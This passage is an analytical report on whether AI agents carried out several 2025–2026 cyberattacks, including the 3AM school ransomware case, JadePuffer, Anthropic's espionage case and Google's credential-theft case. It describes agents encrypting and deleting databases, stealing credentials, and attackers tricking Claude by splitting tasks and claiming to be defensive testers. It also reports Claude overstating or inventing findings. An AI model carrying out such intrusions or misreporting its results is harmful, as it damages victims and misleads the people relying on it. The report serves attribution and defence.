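A language model working from memory can easily make such a mistake. It generates text one word or piece of a word at a time, using probabilities it learned in training, and without a search tool it can't check a manual. The port for ordinary web traffic appears so often in its training text that the right number is far more probable than any other. The port for one backup product appears much less often, and similar sentences about the same product contain different ports. The model will usually produce a number anyway, because few scripts in its training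 text include a note that the writer didn't know the port. The result looks right and may combine parts of several real examples.

Suppose 100 passages in the training text give a port for Veeam's API: 55 give the port of an older interface, 35 give the correct port, and 10 give some other port. A model that reproduced those proportions would be wrong 65% of the time. Naming the product version in the request could make the correct answer more likely, and a model with web search could check the manual. If a model did make this mistake, it probably had no search tool or didn't use it.

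People also work from memory, and Veeam's interfaces are easy to confuse. Baciu links to Veeam's *Requesting Authorization*, a page for version 12 of the main product, Veeam Backup & Replication. A second Veeam product, Enterprise Manager, controls several backup servers from one place and has its own API. Veeam's *HTTP Authentication*, updated in September 2026, describes how programs log in to that API, and the *Ports* page for Enterprise Manager lists the default ports.

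| Interface | Documented port | How a client logs in |
|---|---|---|
| Backup & Replication API, version 12 | 9419 | It exchanges a username and password for a temporary token |
| Enterprise Manager API | 9398 (9399 if unencrypted) | It sends an encoded username and password in the request's header, a method called Basic authentication, and receives a session token |
| Enterprise Manager website | 9443 (9080 if unencrypted) | A person signs in through a browser |

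Baciu reports two errors, the wrong port and the wrong login method. A single confusion between real interfaces could explain them, since someone who wrote a call for Enterprise Manager and sent it to Backup & Replication would make both errors. Either a person or a model could make that mistake.

The older interface also predates the newer one by several years. Veeam's documentation for version 9.5 lists port 9399 with Basic authentication, while the separate API for Backup & Replication arrived only with version 11, according to Veeam's *Unleashing Modern Automation with new RESTful APIs in V11*. Scripts and tutorials from before then would contain the older details, which could appear in both a model's training text and an attacker's saved notes.

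The correct port has since changed again, and the API in the current version listens on port 443, according to Veeam's *Ports* page for Backup & Replication. Port 9419 remains in use for Swagger, a web page for exploring and testing the API, and for compatibility with older programs. Veeam's support staff, quoted in *Veeam B&R 13 change web service port 443* (2025), said customers cannot change the new port. A call to 443 would conflict with the manual page that Baciu cites but could be right for a newer server. A newer server would explain the port, but probably not the login method.

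Veeam's user forums contain several mix-ups of this kind. Loupas asked in *Some API questions* how to choose between the two APIs. Loupas had also found an address on port 9443 that looked like part of the Enterprise Manager API but was missing from its manual. An attacker who copied such an address from a browser would have an undocumented port and perhaps the website's own login method.

In *Veeam.RestApiService is not listening on port 9419*, an administrator followed the manual and found nothing listening on the documented port, because the licence did not include the API. A Veeam product manager at first thought that a setting with the value 9419 belonged to Enterprise Manager, which uses other ports. In *Unable to make any api call*, Fann asked for help and a Veeam employee posted code from an old script, then concluded that the login had changed since they wrote it. These threads show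 that experienced people, including Veeam's own staff, make such mistakes without using an AI model, but they can't show how often, because the people who post on help forums are those with problems.

Baciu's description of the error includes neither the port nor the login method the attacker used. Ladner also omits both, and puts the error under a heading that attributes it to the model's knowledge, which assumes the conclusion. Coker doesn't mention the call. The missing details matter because different ports would suggest different explanations:

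- Port 9398 with Basic authentication would suggest a confusion with Enterprise Manager, or no mistake at all if the school estate had that product installed.
- Port 9443 would suggest that someone copied an address from the Enterprise Manager website.
- A port that no Veeam product uses would be better evidence of invention by a model, unless the estate's administrators had chosen that port themselves. Veeam lets customers change the Enterprise Manager ports during installation.

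It would also help to know whether the call was the attacker's first attempt. An attacker who got no answer on the documented port, as the administrator in the forum did, might reasonably have tried other ports.

Bitdefender could test its explanation with fairly little effort. Its researchers could repeatedly ask a range of models to write the same call without access to the manual, count how often the attacker's exact combination appeared, and search public code for it. The error would be good evidence that a model wrote the call if models often produced the combination and no public script contained it, but weak evidence if the combination appeared in an old tutorial.

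### Confirmation files, labelled output and numbered revisions

A confirmation file is a small file that a script writes to record that a step has worked. It is useful in an agentic loop because the model's only information about the target is what the program sends back, and the file gives it something definite to check. Developers also train coding models on tasks graded by automatic tests, which probably makes the models more likely to add their own checks.

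A person running commands on another machine has the same problem. When someone starts a program remotely through WMI, the reply shows little more than whether it started. The WMI tool in the Impacket toolkit therefore saves the output to a temporary file and reads it back, whether a person or a model is using it. The attacker on the school network worked through WMI and had an Impacket-style tool, so there would be some files recording results even if no model was involved. Administrators who change settings on hundreds of computers also leave marker files, so that a script can skip the machines it has already dealt with. The wording could help to tell these cases apart, since a full sentence reporting that the script had completed its task successfully would look more like a model's work than an empty file called "done", which anyone might leave.

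Baciu's term "self-labeled output" presumably means results with headings or status words, such as a step's name followed by "success". Models learn to program partly from tutorials, where such labels help the reader. Labels also help in a loop, when the results of several checks come back as one block of text. But people who write hacking tools have long marked successes and failures with symbols in brackets, and administrators who query many computers usually print each one's name beside its result.

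Neat headings in short commands that the attacker meant to use only once would be better evidence of AI use than the same headings in a long script that the attacker meant to keep. A person in a hurry will usually leave headings out because each one has to be typed, while a model can add them in almost no time.

Numbered revisions seem the weakest of the four signs. Programmers normally track changes with version-control software, but an intruder working on somebody else's server is unlikely to have it, and people without it often save "script2" beside "script1". Using a chatbot can also produce a numbered series, because the chatbot often rewrites the whole script when the user reports an error, and the user may save each version separately.

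A series of that kind might even fit a person using a chatbot better than an agent running in a loop, because coding agents usually edit an existing file instead of saving a new one. However, an agent working through a remote connection may have no editing tool and have to send a complete file each time.

The differences between the revisions would be more useful than their numbers. A person fixing a script generally changes only the faulty lines, while a model that rewrites the whole file may also reword comments and rename variables in parts that already worked. Bitdefender could publish a count of these unnecessary changes without revealing how the scripts work.

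The three habits also overlap, since someone who labels output carefully is more likely to write confirmation files and keep old versions. Suppose each of the four signs (the Veeam error and the three habits) is three times as common in model-written text as in text by people. If the signs were independent, finding all four would multiply the odds that a model wrote the text by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, raising even odds to a probability of about 99%. If the three habits are one habit of tidy scripting, the odds are multiplied by only 3 × 3 = 9, and the probability is 90%. The factor of three is a guess, and with a factor of 1.5 the second calculation gives 69%. Without better information about how often people do these things, there is little reason to prefer any of these results.

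### Research on detecting model-written code

Researchers have tried to replace this kind of judgement with detectors trained on code of known origin. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of more than a million samples in seven programming languages, with output from 43 models. It includes code that people and models wrote together, and samples designed to fool a detector. Both are relevant to the school attack, since a criminal may edit a model's script before using it. *AICD Bench* (2026) is larger, with two million samples, 77 models and nine languages.

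Orel and colleagues report that existing detectors worked poorly on languages and types of program outside their training data. *AICD Bench* found the same weakness in both older statistical methods and neural networks. According to *AICD Bench*, most earlier evaluations measured accuracy only on code similar to the training data, so a high score is a poor guide to how well a detector would work on an intruder's PowerShell scripts.

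*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) describes how seven detectors originally made for ordinary prose performed on program code. Its percentages imply about 80,000 samples, roughly half written by people. Only 7.6% of the samples came from networking, distributed systems and security, the category closest to the scripts in this case. Single detectors gave unbalanced results, so the researchers combined several.

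Even a good detector of model-written scripts would raise false alarms, and these matter more when such scripts are rare. A detector might catch 90% of model-written scripts and wrongly flag 5% of those written by people. If models wrote 500 of 1,000 scripts, it would flag 450 correctly and 25 by mistake, so about 95% of its flags would be right. If models wrote only 50, it would flag 45 correctly and about 48 by mistake, so just under half would be right. Nobody knows what share of ransomware affiliates' scripts are written by models. If the share is high, Bitdefender is more likely to be right that a model wrote these scripts, but the finding is also less remarkable, because many attacks run entirely by people would contain such scripts too.

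Short commands are harder to judge than scripts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that looks for sudden changes of style to catch instructions hidden in a text to hijack a language model. The detector does not classify texts of under 100 tokens because its measurements are unstable at that length. A 300-character command is roughly 75 to 100 tokens, so many single commands would fall below the limit.

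The instability is partly due to sample size. If a stylistic feature makes up a share p of someone's tokens, the share measured in a sample of n tokens has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a feature that makes up 10% of the tokens, a sample of 100 gives a standard error of three percentage points, so the measured share could easily be anywhere from 4% to 16%. With 1,000 tokens, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. The calculation treats tokens as independent, which probably overstates the precision of these estimates. Windows commands also leave little room for style, because the names of programs and options are fixed. An analyst who judges by eye has the same difficulty and would do better to rely on the longer scripts.

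### Who wrote the text and who ran it

Even proof that a model wrote every script would not rule out any of the four explanations for the school attack, because a person or a conventional program could have run scripts that a chatbot produced weeks earlier.

Criminals use model-written tools in schemes that people run. The security company Elastic found many traces of AI in the PowerShell scripts of a banking-fraud toolkit it calls SCMBANKER, and concluded that the operator had used a language model. The toolkit can monitor victims' banking sessions and show them false screens to support fraudulent phone calls. These functions help a human fraudster, and the traces in the scripts are not evidence that a model directed the fraud.

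The argument that a model wrote the scripts depends on their style and on how quickly new versions appeared. Bitdefender doesn't argue that the work on the school network was too difficult for the attackers. Coker quotes the company as saying that the approach needed no skill or spending beyond what they already had, so a capable person could have written the scripts.

The scripts would be better evidence about who ran the attack if Bitdefender matched each revision with the failure before it. If a long new version appeared within a minute of an error and fixed a detail that only the error message could have revealed, the most likely explanation would be an AI model running in an automated loop or a person using a chatbot.

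## The joining of the school domains and the signs of a human operator

Bitdefender found its clearest example of this cycle of error and correction on 19 September, when the attacker joined three of the estate's domains.

### What it takes to link domains

Separate Active Directory domains hold no record of one another, so an administrator must configure both to link them. Each needs an entry for the trust, and the two entries must share a secret that the domains use to authenticate each other. Servers in each domain must be able to find those in the other by name, which usually means changing the name-lookup settings on both sides. Their clocks must agree to within a few minutes, and any firewall between the schools must allow the traffic through. Baciu calls this mechanical work in which the order of steps matters and one wrong detail stops everything. The error message doesn't always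 identify the fault, since a mistyped name and a blocked connection can both look like a missing server.

Even with a trust in place, an account from one domain can't do anything in the other until someone gives it permission. Creating a two-way trust ordinarily takes administrator rights in both domains. The attacker therefore probably already had powerful accounts in all three domains, and built the trusts so that one planted account would work in all of them.

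Coker reports that building the trusts and spreading the planted account's access took about three hours. According to Baciu, once the trusts existed, the attacker tested them with several diagnostic commands and restarted the Windows service behind the secure channel, the protected connection between the domains. The restart suggests that at least one trust didn't work at first, though some people restart services out of habit.

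### Whether the task points to a model

Baciu argues that models are well suited to repetitive set-up work in which each error message helps to correct the next attempt. This is plausible, because administrators have written a great deal about errors with domain trusts, and most of them are probably in the models' training data. A ransomware affiliate may also have set up few trusts before, and so have more reason to ask for help than a professional administrator.

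This is a good reason to expect that an attacker with a model would use it here, but it is weak evidence that this attacker had one. Suppose affiliates who use models create trusts in 6% of their intrusions, and other affiliates in 4%. Finding new trusts would then multiply the odds of AI use by 1.5, which would raise a 50% probability to 60%. The true ratio could be closer to one. Coker reports that Bitdefender lists trusts between domains among the typical approaches seen in other ransomware incidents, though that may include attackers who used existing trusts.

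The probes and the restart also don't show whether a person or a model was responsible. Testing a new trust and restarting the service are ordinary troubleshooting steps that a person could take from a manual or a model could reproduce from its training text. Evidence that the attacker changed the configuration in response to a particular error would be more useful, but Baciu's description of this stage doesn't include the errors.

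Conventional automation is also possible. ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit* (2026) describes a criminal toolkit with a panel that automatically mapped Active Directory networks. The panel looked like the most AI-driven part of the toolkit, but it reportedly did not contain a language model that reasoned for itself. The comparison is limited because mapping a network is easier to automate than repairing a broken trust, but it shows how easily an observer could mistake ordinary automation of this kind of work for AI.

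In another case, Microsoft linked an intrusion at an internet provider to a specific AI attack tool, CyberStrikeAI, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). This is firmer evidence because a link to a known tool is evidence about what the attacker used, regardless of the task.

### How long the work should have taken

As a rough guess, an administrator who has linked domains before and has working credentials for both might need 20 to 30 minutes per pair, including the name-lookup settings and a test. Three domains make three pairs, so linking them all would take 60 to 90 minutes, leaving at least half of the three hours for fixing faults and giving the planted account its permissions. A skilled person could have done this in the time without AI, but someone learning on the job might have struggled, so the time taken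 would be more informative if we knew how experienced the attacker was.

The times between individual commands would be more useful than the total, but Baciu gives them only for commands from 13 September, six days earlier, when the attacker was testing connections to other machines. He calls the trusts the clearest example but gives no times there, and Coker gives only the three-hour figure.

News coverage can easily give the impression that the quick retries were part of the work on the school domains. Pricop (2026), in *Bitdefender experts detect hybrid ransomware attack*, quotes a company press release that mentions the domains as "the clearest example" immediately after the quick retries. But Ladner directly describes retries within a minute as part of the attempts to get into the different domains. If some of the quick retries came from the work on the trusts, their timing would support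 Bitdefender's case far better than the nature of the task does.

A count of the commands would also help. A loop running nonstop at the pace of the quick retries, 40 to 101 seconds apart, would send about 107 to 270 commands in three hours, while a person sending one every two to sixteen minutes would send 11 to 90. A mixed session could fall anywhere between these extremes, but a low count would limit how much of the session a loop could have run. If there were only thirty commands, for example, a loop at that pace could have accounted for less than an hour.

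### What points to a person

A person was almost certainly involved in the attack, if only to obtain the ransomware from the 3AM group and choose to use it. According to UC Today's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*, Sysdig later clarified that even JadePuffer, which early reports called fully autonomous, had a human operator. It is uncertain how much of the school attack a person directed. According to Woollacott's summary, Bitdefender believes a person picked the objectives and left the repetitive work to an agent.

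The main evidence for this view is that the commands before the retries on 13 September were slower and simpler. Bitdefender reads the pauses as a person thinking, and the press release that Pricop quotes says the same of pauses before "important decisions". But slowness is weaker evidence of a person than speed is of a program, because a program can wait for any length of time, while a person can type only so fast. A program may pause because its user is away or hasn't yet approved the next command. Simple commands are also weak evidence, because a model given a simple task will often write a short command.

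Another sign is the attacker's choice of names for the two new administrator accounts, which Pricop reports were meant to blend in with a school's list of accounts. A person could learn what such a list looks like by glancing at the directory, but a model that had just received the list as output could imitate it at least as easily.

The theft of 40 finance-related files is a sign of a financial motive more than of a human operator. The theft looks selective, especially beside the 868 gigabytes that the 3AM attacker of 2025 copied, which suggests that someone knew which files would be useful for extortion. But a script can search file names for words like "budget" or "payroll", and a model can sort through a list of files. *Ransomware & IA* (Marchive, 2026) reports that criminals now use AI to get value out of stolen data as well as to conduct attacks.

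The order of the goals is also ambiguous evidence of a human operator. The press release calls the sequence, from stolen backup credentials to encryption, typical of ransomware operations. A model could easily reproduce it because incident reports describing it are widely available online. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) cites the security company NCC Group's finding that JadePuffer could go from exploring a network to encrypting it without a person controlling every step.

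However, there is slight evidence that a person chose the steps. Northwave's *How AI is changing the ransomware kill chain* describes an attacker who seemed to let an AI agent carry out the whole attack. The agent tried several ways in, including multiple weaknesses in applications, whereas the incident responders would have expected a criminal after money to follow a more linear path. The school attack was linear, as far as the published sequence shows. But one case is a thin basis for comparison, and an agent told to follow a playbook would also take a linear path.

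The timing may be a better clue. The encryption happened on a Saturday, when few staff would have been at work, and the connection tests of 12 and 13 September also fell on a weekend. The four days for which Coker dates no events ran from Tuesday to Friday, so an attacker who had administrator accounts by Monday could have been waiting for the schools to empty. A model could suggest such a delay, or a program could keep to a schedule, but ransomware crews have long waited for weekends. The delay therefore probably reflects a person's plan, though the timing doesn't show who typed the commands that weekend.

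Bitdefender inferred this division of labour from two speeds of work, assigning the faster to a model and the slower to a person because of how it expects each to behave. This method would not reveal whether a model also produced the slow commands, or a person the fast ones. The inference is a reasonable guess, and people who use agents for legitimate security testing do divide the work in roughly this way. But the same log could come from an agent that did nearly everything while its user checked in occasionally, or from a person who had prepared some steps better than others.

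### The registry as a channel for data

The attacker also moved data through the Windows registry. Administrators can read and change another computer's registry over the network, so an attacker can store data in a registry entry on one machine and read it from another without saving an ordinary file.

Bitdefender's researchers considered it unusual to move data through the registry, but their remark, as Coker quotes it, is advice on detection and doesn't mention AI. Baciu's list of the usual signs of a model doesn't include the registry either. MITRE's *Modify Registry*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes adversaries hiding information in the registry and changing it on remote machines, neither of which requires AI. Moving data through the registry is rarer than hiding it there, but the attacker may not have invented the method. At least one public variant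 of Impacket's WMI tool returns the output of commands through the registry, and the attacker had brought in a tool of that type. If the attacker's tool did this by default, nobody in the attack made an unusual choice.

### Bitdefender's forecast for 2027

Coker reports that Bitdefender predicts more hybrid attacks in 2027 because they make economic sense for attackers. This prediction is believable even if the school attacker used no AI, because saving labour would attract any criminal who could get an AI agent to do the work.

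It will be hard to check, though. As in this case, an investigator with only the victim's logs may be unable to tell a hybrid attack from a manual one. Security companies are also looking harder for signs of AI, so the number of attacks they call hybrid could rise in 2027 even if criminals' habits stayed the same.

### Defences that work in either case

Defenders could have stopped most of what happened at the schools without knowing who wrote the commands. Research from around the Black Hat security conference similarly concluded that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already face (THE Journal, *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks*, 2026).

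Baciu recommends an alert whenever someone creates a trust between domains. A school estate might add a trust only once every few years, so its staff could investigate every alert. Someone has to be on call to receive the alerts, because the attacker built the trusts and encrypted the machines on the same Saturday, and staff who read an email on Monday would have been too late to stop it.

Bitdefender also advises keeping the administrative accounts of different domains separate and never storing powerful credentials for several domains in one place. A two-way trust ordinarily needs administrator rights on both sides, so an attacker who held them for only one domain would have found it much harder to build the links. The recorded part of the attack began in the backup system. Bitdefender advises treating that system as a target and planning backups to withstand deliberate sabotage, which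 in practice means keeping at least one copy that a stolen administrator account cannot delete.

Two further recommendations are to restrict remote execution and administrative shares (hidden network folders that give administrators access to a computer's disks), and to block command shells on machines that never use them. A rule preventing the database program from starting a shell could have obstructed the connection tests of 12 and 13 September.

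Coker's last recommendation is to install a security agent on every machine. The attacker used a single unmonitored computer to reach 50 others, or somewhat fewer if Pricop is right that the schools had 47 systems in total. According to Pricop, tamper protection blocked the attempt to remove the security software from workstations. The attacker still encrypted 37 machines, possibly because ransomware running on an unmonitored computer can encrypt files on others through shared folders, without running on the protected machines.

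Each retry gives defenders another chance to detect the attack. Ladner describes attacks by AI agents as "loud", because repeated attempts produce a lot of easily detected activity. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of setting off an alert, ten attempts would have a 40% chance of setting off at least one. The real gain is probably smaller, because a rule that misses a command once will usually miss an identical repeat. A person who keeps retrying produces the same kind of activity, so a rule that detects bursts of failed remote commands would work against both people and AI agents. At the schools, the retries of 13 September evidently didn't lead defenders to stop the attacker, who was still active six days later.

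## Attacks in which AI agents did most of the work

Bitdefender inferred a model's part in the school attack from logs on the victim's computers. In three other cases, investigators attributed much longer stretches of an attack to AI agents. Some also had evidence that Bitdefender lacked, including text planted to catch a model, a program from the attacker's server, and an AI company's records of how attackers used its model.

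### JadePuffer's attack on a database

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig published what it called the first documented case of agentic ransomware. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, described "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end" by a language model and named the attacker JadePuffer. The attack took place in late June, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*.

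The agent entered through a machine running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. A known flaw in Langflow let anyone on the internet run code on the machine without logging in. The agent's target was a separate production server with a MySQL database and Nacos, which stores the settings a company's programs need to run and find one another.

On the Langflow machine, the agent searched for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys to cloud and AI services. It copied Langflow's database, then tried default passwords on other systems it could reach and got into a file store that way. It picked out files there whose names suggested they held credentials. It also set the machine to contact the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

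The agent then logged in to the production server's database with the database's most powerful account. It tried several ways into Nacos at once, including a flaw from 2021 and a default signing key public since 2020, and gave itself an administrator account. It spent about eight minutes testing whether it could break out of the database into the computer running it, wrote a file marking that step as finished, and moved on to the extortion.

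The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in the database. It then deleted whole databases. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, said in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) that the extortion took about 30 minutes.

The agent's code generated a random encryption key, printed it once, and never stored it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. An agentic loop normally collects whatever a command prints, so a copy of the key might have survived in the attacker's session record. Criminals who live on ransoms have good reason to check this step, because victims stop paying once they learn that payment doesn't work. The mistake suggests that no experienced person was supervising the agent at that point, though people have also written ransomware with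 faulty key handling.

### The evidence that a model ran the attack

Sysdig captured more than 600 payloads, pieces of code sent to run on a target. Many contained comments in plain English explaining the purpose of each step. One comment introduced a list of "High-ROI databases to drop", meaning those that promised the best return, and another gave a database's size as the reason for deleting it. Clark argues that people don't annotate code they will run once and throw away, while models annotate by default. The comments are a much clearer sign of model-written text than the labelled output in the school attack.

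The comments are less reliable as a record of events. According to the comment about high-return databases, the attacker had already backed up the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. The ransom note claimed stronger encryption than MySQL normally uses.

Clark's best-known evidence is a failed login that the agent corrected in 31 seconds. The agent created its Nacos administrator account at 19:34:24 and failed to log in 12 seconds later. After another 12 seconds, it tried a default password and generated a new encoded password in the same payload. It then took 19 seconds to delete the account and rebuild it with a different encoding method, which completed the 31-second correction. The login worked 11 seconds later, 42 seconds after the failure. Trend Micro's summary slightly understates this time by including the successful login in the 31 seconds.

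Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find the cause and write 15 lines of code. Baciu argues similarly about the school attack, but Clark's timings support the argument better. The steps in the sequence Clark describes came 11 to 19 seconds apart, while the fastest of the nine 3AM retries took 40 seconds. The agent changed the password as well as the encoding, so the successful login doesn't prove that it had identified the fault. But Clark describes other corrections that closely fitted the error. When the database silently blocked a deletion because other data depended on it, the next payload switched off the rule responsible, repeated the deletion and switched the rule back on.

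The most convincing evidence came from text that Sysdig had planted. Clark explained on the podcast that his team hid the location of a resource in ordinary paragraphs, which they encoded and sometimes wrote in rare languages. A conventional program could not extract the location, so a visitor had to decode the text, understand it and work out where to go. The agent did this in sessions weeks apart. A person could have done it too, as Reworr and Volkov recognised when they planted instructions in their honeypots, but not easily at the pace of this attack. A loop is by far the best explanation, because the planted text makes conventional automation very unlikely and the speed makes it very unlikely that a person was at the keyboard.

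Bitdefender had to rely on the schools' ordinary logs, whereas Sysdig could plant text because it controlled the Langflow machine, which was probably a decoy.

### The person behind JadePuffer

After publication, Clark qualified the claim in interviews. "A human still set up and pointed the operation," he told CyberScoop. This person had also chosen the victim and provided the servers used to control the attack and receive stolen data. On the podcast in August, Clark said that "there's always a human behind it" and that he didn't think it mattered how the person set the agent going. It matters a good deal for judging how autonomous the agent was, though it may not matter to a defender trying to stop the attack.

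The origin of the database password is less certain. Clark wrote only that Sysdig had not seen the agent take it from the victim's environment and that its source was unknown. CyberScoop concluded from this that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in, and IT Pro reported Clark as saying that a human found the initial credentials. That is the most likely explanation, but it rests on Sysdig not having recorded a theft. The attacker could also have bought the password, or an agent could have stolen it in a session that Sysdig never saw.

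Sysdig doesn't seem to have corrected the report itself. A later version of Clark's text, which links to a follow-up from 20 July, still describes the operation as driven end to end by a model and has no correction notice. Readers who saw only the report or the first news coverage would have missed the qualification. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) had "no human at the keyboard" in its headline, which is compatible with what Clark said later. But the article also stated that a model "planned, executed, and adapted the entire operation", which conflicts with Clark's later account because a person picked the victim and prepared the servers.

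The ransom note also casts doubt on the person's role. Its Bitcoin address is a standard example in technical documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from training data. But the address also belongs to a live wallet with 737 transactions, and the attacker might own it. Clark couldn't tell whether the address came from the model or the attacker, because Sysdig had no access to the agent's instructions. If the model made up the payment details, the operator started an extortion scheme without arranging to collect the money.

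In July the same attacker returned to the Langflow machine with a finished ransomware program. This time Sysdig obtained evidence from the attacker's side, by downloading the program from a server the attacker controlled (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER evolves*). The program targeted about 180 types of file, including many used to store AI models. It locked the encryption key so that the attacker could later unlock it, which fixed the mistake that had made the first ransom pointless. The main evidence that one attacker was behind both attacks is that the program gave the same contact address as the June ransom note.

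The program itself is poor evidence of who was in control. Clark said on the podcast that it is hard to tell whether AI built a program of this type, and a person or an agent could have started it. His evidence for an agent in the second attack again comes from commands on the Langflow machine. When a download failed, the attacker wrote a series of scripts to get the program running another way. Clark's table lists seven versions, 22 to 144 seconds apart.

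These gaps weaken the objection that the 3AM retries were too slow for an agent. The retries were slow compared with the 31-second repair, but they fall within the range of JadePuffer's second attack. But the gaps also give little support to the idea that a loop keeps a steady pace whatever it is writing. JadePuffer's longest gap was more than six times its shortest, while the 3AM retries varied by a factor of about 2.5. This comparison is rough because JadePuffer's scripts were probably longer than the 3AM commands.

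### Anthropic's espionage case

Eight months before JadePuffer, Anthropic described a larger operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, the company found a group using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

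The attackers built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers told Claude they worked for security firms carrying out defensive tests. Claude explored networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The framework tracked progress, so work could resume after a break lasting days.

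People picked the targets and made a few later decisions. They approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In another, a database extraction, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to 20 minutes.

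Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but it is unclear what the percentage measures. Anthropic describes it in one place as a share of "tactical operations", and in another puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort". By working time, the human share in the two examples was between 1% and 14%. By number of requests it would be smaller, because Claude handled several a second at the busiest times. By decisions about whom to attack, it would be 100%. The estimate suggests that the model did most of the hands-on work, but it isn't comparable with percentages from other cases.

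Claude's errors also slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They could have done some of that checking outside Claude, where Anthropic would not have seen it, so the human share of the work may be higher than estimated.

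Security researchers criticised the report when it appeared because they could not check it. Anthropic names no victims and publishes none of the technical details that let other companies search their own records, such as the attackers' network addresses or fingerprints of their files. Clark's reports include both. Anthropic had good reasons to withhold victims' names and stolen data, but those reasons don't obviously extend to the attackers' addresses. The misuse of Claude is embarrassing for the company, but the report also presents Claude's abilities as crucial for defence, so a striking account of them helps to sell the product.

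### The theft of credentials in under six hours

In September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular survey of how attackers misuse AI, described a case in which criminals used several AI agents together. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the credential thefts to an attacker who seemed to be after money. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written playbooks. The agents scanned for targets and collected credentials. They dealt with faults and changed network addresses without an operator.

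The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the stolen credentials belonged to third parties, so the first victim served mainly as a base. CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of 2026 and says the six hours included building the framework. If that is right, the thefts took less time.

The attack traffic came from the victim's own addresses, which suggests that at least part of the framework ran on the victim's systems. Investigators may well have found the prompt and playbooks there, which would explain how they could describe them. These files would be far better evidence of an agent loop than the pace of commands. They would also be evidence of human planning, because somebody prepared the playbooks before the agents started, even if a model helped write them.

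### What each kind of evidence can prove

The traces that an attack leaves on a victim's systems record which commands ran and when, and sometimes their output. A fast enough pace can make it implausible that a person typed the commands, and a fixed script is implausible if the attacker responds to the meaning of a text. But the traces can't rule out a person who reads each command and presses a key to approve it. Even JadePuffer's gaps of 11 to 19 seconds leave time for that, although approving more than 600 payloads would have been tedious. Clark reasonably infers from the speed that the agent corrected the login "without human intervention".

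Material from an attacker's server varies more in value. A finished program, like the one Sysdig downloaded, is evidence of what the attacker could do and how much they prepared. Prompts and session logs are much better evidence because they can contain, in order, the person's instructions, the model's replies and any approvals. Cisco's Talos group found such prompts on attackers' machines. The 3AM attacker sent the schools' files to a server the attacker controlled, so there was at least one machine to look for, but Coker doesn't report that anyone examined it.

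An AI provider's logs are the best evidence of who chose the next command. They contain each request and the model's reply, so an investigator can see whether the model wrote a command and whether a new instruction arrived before it. The provider still can't see who or what sent a request. A person can paste in an error message that a program would otherwise have sent, and the two requests may look the same. Anthropic relied partly on speed to tell people from programs, as Clark and Baciu did, but it saw several requests a second, which is much faster than anyone could paste.

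An AI provider's logs also cover only its own service. An attacker may use another company's model, or run one on hardware that no AI company monitors. The Hacker News describes a China-linked group that Google suspects of breaking into cloud systems and running an openly available model there.

The best proof would come from matching two of these sources. Suppose a provider's log contains a command in a model's reply, the victim's server runs the same command two seconds later, and the next request to the model contains the output, with no instruction from a person in between. A hundred commands in a row that followed this pattern would leave little doubt that a model was running that part of the attack. Neither Clark nor Anthropic published such a match.

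### The school attack beside the other cases

The table compares the four cases. "Inferred" covers conclusions that the investigators drew from their evidence without observing the thing itself.

| | 3AM school attack | JadePuffer, June 2026 | Anthropic's espionage case | Google's credential theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picked the target? | Presumably a person | A person, according to Clark | People | Not reported |
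| Who issued the commands? | Disputed: a person, with a model possibly handling retries | An agent | Mostly agents, between human approvals | Agents, once the attacker had broken in |
| What did investigators observe? | Commands and their times on the victim's systems | Code sent through a machine Sysdig controlled, and the response to planted text | Requests to Claude and its replies | Evidence from Mandiant's investigation, perhaps including the prompt and playbooks |
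| What did they infer? | That a model read errors and wrote the retries | That nobody intervened during the attack | That Claude did 80 to 90% of the work | Probably that no operator stepped in to fix faults |
| What remains unknown? | Whether the attacker used a model at all | Which model, its instructions, and where the database password came from | What people did outside Claude | Which model, and how closely anyone supervised it |

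The 3AM case has the weakest evidence of the four, and its claim is also the smallest. Baciu gives exact intervals for only four commands, while Clark attributes more than 600 payloads to an agent. A modest claim needs less evidence, but a short stretch of activity also gives an investigator less to work with. If a person or a fixed script had sent hundreds of payloads, the person's pauses or the script's failure to adapt would probably have shown.

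The stronger cases don't support the phrase "fully AI-run" without qualification either. People chose the victims in the JadePuffer and Anthropic cases, and an attacker built the framework in Google's. The phrase fits better if it refers only to the intrusion, from the first access to the last command. Clark's account of JadePuffer comes close to meeting that narrower definition, except for the database password. Anthropic's case doesn't, because Claude needed the attackers' approval to go beyond certain points, although it ran for hours between them.

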